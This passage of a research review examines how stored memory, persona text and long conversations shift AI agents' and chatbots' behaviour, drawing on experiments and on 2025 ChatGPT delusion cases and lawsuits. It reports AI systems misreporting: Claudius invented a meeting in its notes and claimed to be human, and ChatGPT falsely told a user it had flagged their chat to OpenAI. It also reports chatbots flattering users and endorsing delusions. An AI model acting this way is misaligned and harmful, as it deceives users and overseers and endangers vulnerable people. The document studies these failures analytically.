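The researchers had decided in advance to treat an average change of less than 0.08 in either direction as negligible. That margin is about half the average gap of 0.165, so the result is better evidence against a complete reset than against a partial one. An average near zero can also hide changes in opposite directions. In the session that all 23 models read, drift in four Anthropic models increased after a compaction about as often as it decreased.

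So tone can persist through a model's summary of the conversation, at least within the same session. The test did not load the summary into a new session, where the original system prompt (the developer's instructions, placed before the conversation) might have more influence.

### A short reminder as a remedy

In the same study, the researchers tested an "anchor", a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens inserted once between the session and the question. It reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then demonstrates answering with a bare one-line command. With the anchor, nearly all the models scored close to 3, including those that had barely drifted.

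A model that has just read that it has no preferences will probably decline to name a favourite language, so part of this success is simple obedience. To find out how much any interruption would help, Ding and colleagues also inserted exchanges of the same form about unrelated matters, such as unit conversions. These are the average scores for Claude Sonnet 5 in ten sessions:

| Inserted text | Average score |
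|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Unrelated exchanges of the same form | 1.90–2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| Anchor's instructions before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

An unrelated exchange restored part of the assistant's usual tone, but the anchor's content made its effect about 0.9 points larger than that of the best closely matched exchange. The anchor still worked 100 assistant messages later. Other text can therefore reverse a shift caused by text in the model's input. However, the anchor does not change stored memory, so a summary that records the out-of-character replies would remain for the next session.

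### An agent that lost its identity text

In February 2026, a personal agent named Paul was greeted by its user on the messaging service Discord after a series of automatic "heartbeat" checks. The agent spoke of Paul as somebody else and claimed that it could not use Discord. It ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and a customised version of OpenClaw, software for running agents continuously.

In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) tested and rejected the initial explanation that repeated machine-like exchanges had gradually displaced the persona in a self-reinforcing loop. When the system prompt contained the description of Paul on every turn, the failure never occurred in 46 attempts, even when Fraile Navarro replayed the original conversation word for word.

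The actual cause was a software fault. The software supplied the persona text when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. In one test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. The conversation history remained intact, so the model could still read that it had been Paul, but it no longer had the instruction to keep that persona.

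Fraile Navarro then varied the persona text and the number of heartbeats before the user's message. A session counted as a failure if the agent answered with the heartbeat code, did not recognise the channel it was using, or treated Paul as someone else.

| Heartbeats | Failures without persona text on resumed turns | Failures with persona text on every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
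| 3 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| 7 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

The failure rate did not rise with more heartbeats, which Fraile Navarro takes as evidence against a cumulative "echo-chamber" effect. That column alone is weak evidence, because the rate was already 10 out of 10 after one heartbeat and could not increase. The runs with the persona text are more convincing, because their failure rate could have risen but stayed at zero.

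The conversation history still affected the outcome. When the agent had a conversation rich in references to its persona, rather than a heartbeat, just before the persona text disappeared, it did not treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions. Restoring the text prevented the failure in all 10 sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it. In a further test, restoring it mid-conversation brought the Paul persona back in all five attempts.

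Agents often lost the persona without showing it. When the user's greeting did not mention Paul by name, none of ten agents without the persona text showed obvious confusion, but all ten said they were Claude when asked who was speaking. Arguing with a confused agent sometimes restored normal conversation but not the persona. Of 18 agents that apparently recovered this way, only one still spoke as Paul, compared with all 17 in the control group. Fraile Navarro revised the scoring scheme behind these counts after coders disagreed, but the original scheme gave a similar result, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

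The study covers one model and one kind of software, and its heartbeats ran in quick succession rather than over days. It still gives investigators a reason to check whether a sudden change of character really comes from a memory loop. Here, the software failed to load a correct text, whereas in a memory loop it would load a text that an earlier session had altered. The two can look the same to a user, and telling them apart requires a record of what the model received.

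### An agent with somebody else's memories

Another agent's memory can change an agent's character, just as a missing persona text can. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) built a simulated world in which fifty agents exchanged posts and messages. Each agent had a fixed persona, wrote its own memory and ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model.

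In one version of this world, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They later gave its memory to twenty ordinary agents, which kept their own personas. They also gave the authoritarian agent the memories of ordinary agents. Each resulting combination of persona and memory completed 40 tasks outside the simulation, which yielded 105 measures of behaviour. On the researchers' scale, 0 is the centre of the ordinary group and 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

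| Persona | Memory | Average distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

The researchers summarise this by saying that agents moved about 60 per cent of the way to the donor, whether they received the donor's persona or its memory. The averages in the table give 53 per cent for the persona and 59 per cent for the memory. The scale measures distance from the ordinary group, which is not quite the same as similarity to the donor.

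Much of an agent's character evidently comes from its memory, even when its persona text describes a different character. The memory had this effect because the authoritarian agent wrote it and chose what to record and how to describe it. Ordinary notes about past work could therefore introduce a persona that the developer never specified, even in an assistant with a fixed identity file.

Alisch and colleagues also swapped the memory and conversation history of two agents, then restarted the simulation. The authoritarian agent had fallen silent by then. An ordinary agent that received its memory and history took no action on any platform for 24 hours, and its reasoning resembled the authoritarian agent's in all 45 turns. Because the researchers swapped both, this test cannot separate the effects of memory and conversation history.

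These results show that a persona stored in memory can carry over into an agent's behavior, but not that the agent then writes that persona into new memories. The tests outside the simulation ended with the agent's answers, and the measures from the restarted simulation covered messages, actions and reasoning, but not the content of new memory entries. All the evidence on authoritarian memory comes from one donor and one model, so other personas might carry over less strongly.

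### Agents that revise their own profiles

An agent that can edit its identity file can reinforce a change more directly. It reads the file, acts, records what happened and then rewrites the file based on that record. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MICROVERSE*, set up this full cycle with 25 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in a simulated desert where water was scarce. The agents' characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless.

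Each agent had two profiles, which listed its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The initial profile never changed. The current profile began as a copy of it, which the agent could revise when it reflected. The agent saw both profiles on every turn. It rated each new memory from 1 to 10 for importance, and a reflection began when the total of these ratings reached a threshold.

The first study had nine runs of up to 300 turns, three at each of three rates of water loss. In a second study, the researchers changed the threshold to see how it affected the number of revisions. There was one run of 40 turns at each threshold:

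| Threshold for reflection | Agents that changed their profile | Average turn of first change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 |

There were only 8 changes among 75 agents, partly because the reflection prompt included the line "most reflections change nothing, and that is the expected outcome". A personal assistant encouraged to update its identity file might do so far more often.

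The few changes mostly made the profiles stricter. In the first study, agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In the second study, the ruthless group gained two boundaries at each of the two lower thresholds, all protecting others, and none at the highest. The deeply helpful group did not change on this measure. If these few cases indicate a trend, it was away from the assigned ruthless character and towards the way developers train assistants to behave.

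Ng and colleagues had planned several controls that would help explain this but had not run them. Agents without an assigned persona would show which boundaries the model tends to write without one. A world with plenty of water would show whether hardship matters, and a reflection prompt without the initial profile would show whether seeing two versions encourages an agent to report a change.

Deaths also distort the results, because a dead agent cannot revise its profile. Only 3 of 75 agents lived to the end in the three runs for which the researchers report survival by type of character. Nine agents changed their profile at the lowest rate of water loss and four at each of the higher rates, perhaps because agents with more water lived long enough to reflect.

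A water trader called Hale came closest to a self-reinforcing change. In one of the nine runs, it revised its profile five times, repeatedly returning to the difference between real change and mere reorganisation, and eventually described itself as "capable of self-deception". The earlier revisions may have prompted the later ones, since Hale could read them each time. But Hale never completed a trade, and repeated failure might have led it to the same conclusion without the earlier revisions. To separate these explanations, a researcher could copy the simulation after the first revision, undo that revision in half the copies, and count how often similar revisions followed in each half. Without such a comparison, the study shows that profile changes can persist and accumulate, but not that one change causes the next.

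It also doesn't show that the agents behaved differently after they revised their profiles. The section on read-only access discusses whether developers should lock the identity file.

### A shopkeeper that claimed to be human

Researchers can repeat a simulation, but most reports from real use describe a single event. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic carried out the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could keep notes because the full history of the business would not have fit in its context window.

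On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a person at Andon Labs who did not exist. When a real employee objected, it threatened to find another supplier. The next morning, it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius sent several emails to Anthropic's security team.

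Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with the security team at which it had supposedly learned that, as a joke, someone had modified it to believe it was human. No such meeting took place. Claudius gave this explanation to employees and returned to normal work.

The note is a clear example of a false entry written while an agent was out of character, but it did not prolong the episode. Claudius stopped claiming to be human after writing it, so the false memory may even have helped it return to its role. Anthropic could not explain why the episode began or how it ended. The published account does not test whether memory started it, which would require finding an earlier entry that suggested Claudius was a person and showing that removing that entry prevented the claim.

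### Spiral personas

For many chatbot users, stored text about a persona may lie outside the assistant's memory. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) describes chatbot characters she calls spiral personas, after one of their recurring themes. These characters often claim to be sentient, and their replies encourage users to "awaken" more of them. Some users post messages online on the characters' behalf.

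Users carry these personas between chats by saving text and pasting it into a new conversation. The follow-up essay *Persona Parasitology* refers to "seeds" and "spores" that spread the personas between users and models. Lopez offers to archive the description of a persona if its user has an unhealthy relationship with the AI but still cares about the character. She says she may later run the archived personas together, which assumes that text is enough to bring them back.

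This resembles the memory cycle, except that the user stores and retrieves the text. A persona writes a description of itself, and the user pastes it into a new chat, where the model may write another. Deleting ChatGPT's memory would not stop the process, because the text would still be on the user's computer or on Reddit.

Lopez began by asking what chatbots were doing with users who had apparently become psychotic. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, she searched through "hundreds if not thousands" of possible accounts on Reddit and a few other websites. She concluded that psychosis was the wrong category, since most of the cases she found did not involve a break with reality and many seemed fairly harmless.

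A search like this can show that a pattern exists, but not how common it is. Lopez looked for unusual accounts, and people who post about an awakened AI are easier to find than people who pasted the same text into a chat and got an ordinary answer. Public posts also rarely include the full conversation or the user's memory settings. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes the search in almost the same words, so it should not count as an independent source.

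The similarity between personas has several possible explanations. Users may have copied one another's texts, but the same model could also produce similar characters for people who had never seen those texts. Users interested in mysticism might ask similar questions, and they choose which replies to save and share. If a text spreads because people like it, the number of copies can grow even if the persona is no stronger in the tenth chat than in the first.

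This field report gives the best reason of any to suspect that a persona can reproduce through stored text, but it is not a controlled test. A researcher could run one without human users by switching memory off, pasting a spiral text into a new chat, and asking the model to write a description of itself for a future chat. Only that description would go into the next chat, where the model would get the same request, and so on. Other chains could begin with a neutral text of the same length. If the persona appeared more often in the chains that began with the spiral text and remained recognisable over many rounds, the text would be reproducing it.

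## Case reports and transcripts of ChatGPT users in 2025

In 2025, after weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, some people came to believe that they had made a world-changing discovery or awakened a conscious being. Several of them, and several of their relatives, blame the memory upgrade that OpenAI released that April. Testing this claim in a single case requires knowing what ChatGPT had stored about the person, whether a new chat loaded it, and whether the reply would have been different without it. Court filings and news reports sometimes contain part of the answer to the first two questions, but not to the third, because they record only what happened.

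### Two changes in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to all of a user's past chats. Two weeks later, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 April | Memory of all past chats starts for Plus and Pro subscribers outside most of Europe |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI rolls out the more flattering GPT-4o |
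| 27 April | A new system prompt reduces the flattery |
| 28 April | OpenAI begins to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed explanation |
| 3 June | Free users begin to receive memory of past chats |

Many people had only one of the two changes. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Memory To Draw on Full Conversation History*, the first wave of the memory upgrade left out the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, and subscribers could switch the feature off. So whether the upgrade could have contributed to a case depends on the person's country, subscription and settings.

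Willison cites an investigation by Johann Rehberger, who found that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of earlier conversations and inserted it into every new chat. The memory also listed recent chats, but according to notes that Willison quotes, this list contained only the user's messages. That would have slowed the spread of ChatGPT's errors, unless the summary included them or the user repeated them. A user who believed in a great discovery would probably have repeated it often.

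The second update, which came within two weeks of the first, also involved memory. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it combined several changes meant to help the model make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. One of them was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies.

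In one sentence on the same page, OpenAI said it had seen cases in which user memory worsened the effects of sycophancy, but added that "we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it". This is weak reassurance, because the company published it only three weeks after the memory upgrade, gave no figures, and acknowledged that its pre-release tests did not yet track sycophancy. The experiments on stored profiles, most of them published later, found that a profile makes many models more agreeable, though by very different amounts.

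The staggered release would have allowed a better comparison. From 10 to 24 April, eligible subscribers had the new memory without the flattering update. For a few days afterwards, free users and people in Britain had the flattering update without the new memory. OpenAI could check whether, after each date, eligible subscribers' conversations changed more than other users' did. It would have to compare changes rather than levels, because people who pay for ChatGPT probably use it more.

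The first warning signs came before either change. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI's leaders received an influx of strange emails in March 2025. The senders said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and shed light on mysteries of the universe. In the same month, OpenAI and MIT researchers published a study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy users also give a memory system the most to store, so a higher rate of crises among people with full memories would not by itself show that memory was the cause.

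### Allan Brooks and a million words

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father from Toronto, came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. He had no history of mental illness. Nolan (2025) reports in the Chinese edition of Fortune that Brooks and ChatGPT exchanged a million words over 300 hours. The conversation lasted about three weeks in May, according to Longreads. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update, so that version of GPT-4o cannot have caused the episode.

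Published accounts do not establish whether Brooks had one very long chat or several, so memory may not have played a part, though it seems the obvious explanation. If he had only one chat, ChatGPT could have kept up the story without any stored summary. If he opened new chats, memory may have carried the formula into them, provided he had a paid subscription and had left the feature on.

Even a single chat of that length would have far exceeded what the model could take in at once. A New York Times report excerpted by FlowingData (2025) put ChatGPT's limit at around 30,000 words a few months earlier. If the limit was still similar in May, ChatGPT's input never held more than a small part of the exchange. The simplest explanation for the belief's presence in later replies is that Brooks himself kept bringing it up. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, in a review for a psychiatry podcast, note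 that ChatGPT assured him more than fifty times that his discovery was real, because he repeatedly asked. Each question put the discovery back into the model's input.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the complete chats. According to Fortune (2025), he found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. The complete record could also help show whether ChatGPT's memory carried the formula from one chat to another. If Brooks opened new chats, a reader could check whether ChatGPT's first replies in each mentioned the formula before he did.

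Brooks eventually stopped believing in the formula with the help of Google's Gemini. Gemini had not taken part in the earlier conversation, which may have made its answer more sceptical. But Gemini is also a different model, so its answer doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have been more sceptical in a fresh chat without memory.

### John Jacquez before and after the upgrade

John Jacquez, a 34-year-old from the San Francisco Bay Area, is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fuelled months of psychosis. He has schizoaffective disorder, an illness with both psychotic and mood symptoms, but says he had been stable since 2019. In September 2024, he asked ChatGPT for feedback on a "mathematical cosmology" he had developed for a book. His family had doubts, but he says ChatGPT told him he was onto something important. Futurism reports that he went to hospital that month.

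That was seven months before ChatGPT could draw on all past chats, so the upgrade cannot have started his crisis. An earlier form of memory, saved facts, may still have contributed. OpenAI had announced it in February 2024, and Fortune (2024) describes a demonstration in which an OpenAI manager gave ChatGPT three facts in three separate chats. A saved fact about the cosmology could have carried over between chats in the same way, but the published case doesn't show that one did.

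According to transcripts in the lawsuit, ChatGPT said within a day of the April upgrade that it was a conscious spiritual being named Amari and that Jacquez's cosmology had brought it into existence. Over the following days, it called him a prophet. He stopped sleeping, became aggressive towards his family and harmed himself. He then spent about four weeks in inpatient and intensive outpatient care.

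Jacquez says he was already in active psychosis when the upgrade arrived, though the timing is striking. The message about Amari shows that the model had the cosmology in its input, which could have come from the new memory or from something Jacquez had written earlier in the same chat. ChatGPT's statement that "I remembered who I AM" is not evidence for either source, since a model can produce such a sentence without any memory.

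Two later events suggest that stored memory was less decisive. On 17 May, weeks after OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update, Jacquez told ChatGPT that he had seen an apparition while short of sleep and in hospital. ChatGPT replied that the vision was a revelation. He began to doubt his beliefs only in August, when OpenAI briefly replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and he noticed that the new model responded to him differently. If his stored memory was still in place, the change of model helped without anyone clearing it. He also credits news reports about similar cases with helping him.

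These are claims by a plaintiff, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Futurism's request for comment.

### Spouses who compared dates

Futurism also spoke to a man whose then-wife believed she had discovered powerful spiritual entities inside ChatGPT. He had contacted another man whose wife was being drawn into similar beliefs. When he mentioned the date of the memory upgrade, the other husband said it matched his own wife's case perfectly.

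Two matching dates are weak evidence. The men had found each other because their stories were alike, and they worked out the timing afterwards, when they could easily have misremembered a crisis that began in late April as starting with an upgrade two weeks earlier. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users that spring, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many marriages must have come under strain in the same month for unrelated reasons. The husbands also could not say what ChatGPT had stored about their wives.

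Other people who recovered from such crises told Futurism that the upgrade made ChatGPT feel like a close friend who really knew them. This suggests that memory can do harm even when everything stored is accurate. If accurate recall makes users trust the assistant more, they may be more likely to believe its next false claim.

The clearest report of one chat affecting later ones concerns a much milder case. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, mentioned to ChatGPT while planning a trip that he was getting divorced. He told the Wall Street Journal that for weeks and months afterwards, it steered unrelated conversations back to his marriage. The source of the stored information is known, and in this report's terms, the fact persisted and propagated. But it was true, so the case provides no evidence about errors.

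The FlowingData excerpt describes the opposite problem, from before the upgrade. Ayrin, a woman who had fallen in love with a ChatGPT character called Leo, reached the length limit of a conversation after about a week. The next version of Leo retained the broad outline of the relationship but got details wrong, such as turning a fictional blonde into a brunette, and Ayrin had to coax the old personality back. Like users who paste descriptions of spiral personas into new chats, she did manually what a memory system might have done.

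### Memory in the lawsuits

Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old man from Colorado, died by suicide after long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT. In its case against OpenAI, his family claims that GPT-4o kept what users told it and brought it up in other chats to create "deeper intimacy", and that memory, sycophancy and humanlike behaviour together made the product more dangerous.

According to Futurism, chat logs show that in his last conversation, ChatGPT referred to earlier ones about his childhood and interests. This is better evidence of retrieval than there is in the Brooks and Jacquez cases, because information from one conversation apparently turned up in another. The information was personal but, as far as the report shows, correct. If the family is right, the harm came from how ChatGPT used accurate memories, and checking them for errors would not have prevented it.

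Michael Lines, a 34-year-old powerlifter with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 1 July 2026. He alleges that conversations with GPT-4o in 2025 turned a manic episode into a weeks-long delusion, during which the chatbot endorsed his belief that he was Jesus Christ, and that they led him to attempt suicide. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) mentions no claim about stored memory. Lines does say that he repeatedly told ChatGPT about his disorder and medication, and that OpenAI therefore knew of his condition. His argument implies that the chatbot made too little use of what he had told it. A stored note about his diagnosis might have protected him if the model had treated it as a reason for caution.

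OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters about the case. The company has said it trains its models to direct people towards help if they express an intention to harm themselves. In response to the lawsuits, it has defended its safety work and said its newer models are less sycophantic. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

The number of lawsuits has grown quickly. *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026) counts at least ten by the end of 2025 against OpenAI and Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI's companion chatbots. Futurism later put the number of individual suits over ChatGPT at more than 20. In an early ruling against Character Technologies, a federal judge rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Neither Futurism nor Reuters reports a court finding that memory harmed a ChatGPT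 user.

Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist, expects causation to be the hardest point for a plaintiff to prove. A company would probably argue that obsessive chatbot use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. He compares the question to the long debate over whether cannabis causes psychosis. Harm from memory is harder to prove than harm from chatbots as a whole, because a plaintiff would have to show that the same conversations would have done less harm without stored memory.

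### Chat logs from nineteen users

News reports quote a few messages from conversations that may contain thousands. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) analyses the logs directly, covering 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users who had suffered psychological harm, according to the users or their relatives. At least 81 per cent of the chats were with GPT-4o.

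The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had Gemini 3 Flash label the whole collection. According to these labels, 15.5 per cent of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2 per cent of its messages and attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5 per cent. These rates are probably too high. In a random sample of 280 messages, each checked for one kind of content, Gemini applied the label to 49, while a majority of human raters applied it to 25.

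Users and the chatbot tended to follow each other's lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. This is a correlation, and people already attached to a chatbot may talk to it for longer.

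Five of the 19 logs consist of a single conversation of between 125 and 1,302 messages, so delusional exchanges can evidently occur within one chat. However, these users may have had other chats that they did not submit, and ChatGPT could have drawn on a summary of those.

Some users built their own memory systems, using rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next and to check that it was still the same one. One user asked ChatGPT for a ritual text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, pasted the text into several conversations and kept revising it. ChatGPT then claimed that the text had caused "emergent behavior". This is a complete memory cycle, but the user carried out every step except writing the replies, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's memory feature did the same.

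We can't tell from the collection how common any of this is, because many participants came from a support group, journalists referred some of the others, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. They also had no comparison group of equally heavy users who came to no harm. If such users receive just as much flattery, flattery alone can't explain the crises.

Even so, one could learn more about memory from the logs than the published analysis reports. Eleven of them span between 346 and 1,006 days, and since the researchers collected them from September 2025 to January 2026, most of the eleven probably include April 2025. One could count how often the first reply in each new conversation mentioned a delusional theme that the user had not yet raised there. If that rate jumped after 10 April among subscribers but not among people without the upgrade, that would be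 good evidence that memory carried the themes from one conversation to the next.

### One delusional conversation and five models

In a controlled experiment with memory removed, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues gave five models the same delusional conversation and measured how their replies changed with its length (*“AI Psychosis” in Context*, April 2026). The popular term “AI psychosis” is in quotation marks in the title because most reported cases involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thought typical of psychosis.

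A researcher created the conversation by playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. Over 116 turns, GPT-5 Instant took the name Anima, claimed to be becoming conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation. The researchers then sent the models new messages in which Lee, for example, proposed stopping his psychiatric medication or claimed that his reflection was a malevolent being. Each model answered twelve such messages with no earlier conversation, with the first 50 turns as context, and with all 116 turns.

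The researchers used the models' programming interface and added no system prompt, so no stored user profile was involved. Human raters scored every reply from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting a delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as referring Lee to outside help. Average scores for two of the models show the contrast:

| Model and measure | No history | 50 turns | 116 turns |
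|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 0.77 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o, safety | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, safety | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.47 |

Without the history, GPT-4o told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness. With the full history, it adopted the persona of Anima and described itself as "an emergent mind", although another model had written Anima's earlier lines. Gemini 3 Pro's risk score also rose, from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 without history, and its further rise was not quite statistically significant.

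Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave safer replies when they had more of Lee's conversation history. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 with no history to 2.71 after 50 turns. Both models also identified his messages as signs of illness more often, and they apologised for having encouraged him earlier. However, in a few replies to the full conversation, Claude accepted parts of the delusion while arguing against acting on it, and once it spoke as Anima again.

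The test used the original GPT-4o from May 2024, which had neither of the changes that OpenAI made in April 2025. A long conversation was still enough for it to follow Lee into his delusion. This fits what was known from Jacquez's first hospital stay, and it means that a delusional exchange can build up within a chat without memory.

The result also suggests how memory might affect later chats. The condition without history resembles a new chat with memory switched off, and in it GPT-4o's risk score was about a third of its score with the full conversation. Nicholls and colleagues did not test a stored summary, which might restore much of that difference or only a little. Jain and colleagues found that a profile can have a stronger effect than the conversation behind it, so a short summary is not necessarily harmless. With a model like GPT-5.2, however, a summary that recorded Lee's symptoms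 might make the first reply in a new chat safer.

The exact scores warrant caution because the researchers generated one reply for each combination of model, message and history, and repeated only two combinations as a check. All the histories came from one invented user. The experiment also lacked a non-delusional conversation of the same length, so it cannot separate the effect of a long history from the effect of a delusional one. This matters less for the question of memory, because a summary of Lee's chats would also contain the delusion.

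### Replaying real conversations without memory

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) tests newer models on part of the chat-log study's collection, and its team included many of the same researchers. It uses 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users, totalling 12,591 messages. A model reads a stretch up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. GPT-5.1 judges whether the reply shows any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. The test then returns to the original transcript for the next message, so a model's own replies never influence what follows.

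The researchers compared GPT-4o's new replies with those the users had originally received. The table shows how often each group of behaviours occurred.

| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Romantic or friendly attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% |

The gap is probably due mainly to how Moore and colleagues chose these stretches, rather than to memory, which was available in ChatGPT but not in the test. They chose them because the original replies were harmful. If a model's replies are sometimes good and sometimes bad, and you rerun only the prompts that got bad ones, the new replies will look better even if nothing has changed. At least a tenth of the original replies also came from other models.

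On the project's website, Moore and colleagues add that some of the remaining gap may be due to ChatGPT's system prompt, a different version of GPT-4o, further context, or memory across conversations. They warn that the test may therefore underestimate how often such behaviour occurs in real products. Rerunning the same stretches with and without each user's stored summary would show how much of the gap is due to memory, but it would require the summaries.

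A separate analysis varied how much of the earlier conversation a model could read, beyond the usual limit of 20 messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent with 350 extra messages. For GPT-5.4, more context was also associated with more delusional content. In an analysis that controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved the same way, 100 extra messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and expressions of attachment by about 6, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

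Like the experiment on Lee, these figures show a harmful effect of long context without any stored memory. They come from real conversations but are less controlled, because only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, and those may differ from short ones in other ways. The results also differ for OpenAI's newer models: GPT-5.2 became safer with more of Lee's history, while GPT-5.4 became somewhat less safe with more of the real transcripts. The two studies used different models, conversations and scoring methods, so it is unclear which of these explains the difference in results.

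Even with at most 20 messages of context, delusional content appeared in 15.6 per cent of GPT-5.4's replies and 64.1 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The judge, GPT-5.1, may have misclassified some of them. The paper reports 77.9 per cent accuracy for the scoring method, but that is the same figure the earlier study obtained with Gemini as the judge, and GPT-5.1 may be more or less accurate.

### The stored text itself

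None of the three transcript studies examined what ChatGPT had stored about a user. ChatGPT's export files can include messages that the user never saw, typically instructions or context that the software had added, and these might contain traces of the stored information. Moore and colleagues left these messages out of their chat-log analysis, although they noted that such messages can influence the visible reply.

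Users could recover some of the stored text with a prompt, first shared by Wyatt Walls and later published by Willison, that asks ChatGPT to print the summary in its input. The summary has headings such as the user's preferences for replies and notable past conversations. A printout made in 2026 would show the summary as it stood that year, not the version ChatGPT had read when a crisis began. ChatGPT might also omit or invent details when printing it.

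OpenAI may still have earlier versions of these summaries and records of when its software loaded them. With both, an investigator could look for a false belief in a summary, find the next chat that loaded that summary, and check whether a later version stated the belief more strongly. Researchers can only ask OpenAI for this material, but a court hearing one of the lawsuits could order the company to produce it.

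## Whether curating the memory breaks the loop

Curation means checking, correcting or deleting memory entries. If it removes a stored error and every copy of it before the next session, the error can't come back from memory. Software can check an entry before storing it, or delete it later if it led to bad results. The user or another person can also read the memory and correct it. In the multiplier from the section on formal models, a check before storing lowers the write-back probability $w$, and later deletion lowers the survival probability $s$. Both depend on recognising the error. Some curators can compare an entry with the result of a task, others with the original conversation or their own knowledge of the user.

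### Agents that copy their own past cases

Software can judge an entry by its results most easily when tasks have a right answer. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that store past tasks with their own solutions and look up similar cases when a new task arrives:

- EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records. It had 2,392 tasks and looked up four past cases for each.
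- AgentDriver predicts a car's path over the next three seconds. It had 2,000 tasks and looked up one case for each.
- CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on a network from data about its traffic. It had 1,200 tasks and looked up three cases for each.

All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments. Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored cases, and the researchers compared four ways of adding new ones. For the loose check, a language model judged whether a solution was good enough to store. For the strict check, the researchers simulated a human reviewer by comparing each solution with the known right answer.

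| New cases stored | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those that passed the loose check | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that passed the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved. Two of the agents solved fewer tasks when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. All three solved the most with the strict check, although the differences for CIC-IoT Agent were small.

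Even a poor check can help. EHRAgent's loose check relied only on the model signaling that it considered the task finished. It let about 1,780 new cases into memory while the agent solved only about 750 tasks, so more than half of the new cases were probably wrong. The agent still solved more than twice as many tasks as it did when it stored everything. With AgentDriver's loose check, however, the agent did worse than it did with no new cases.

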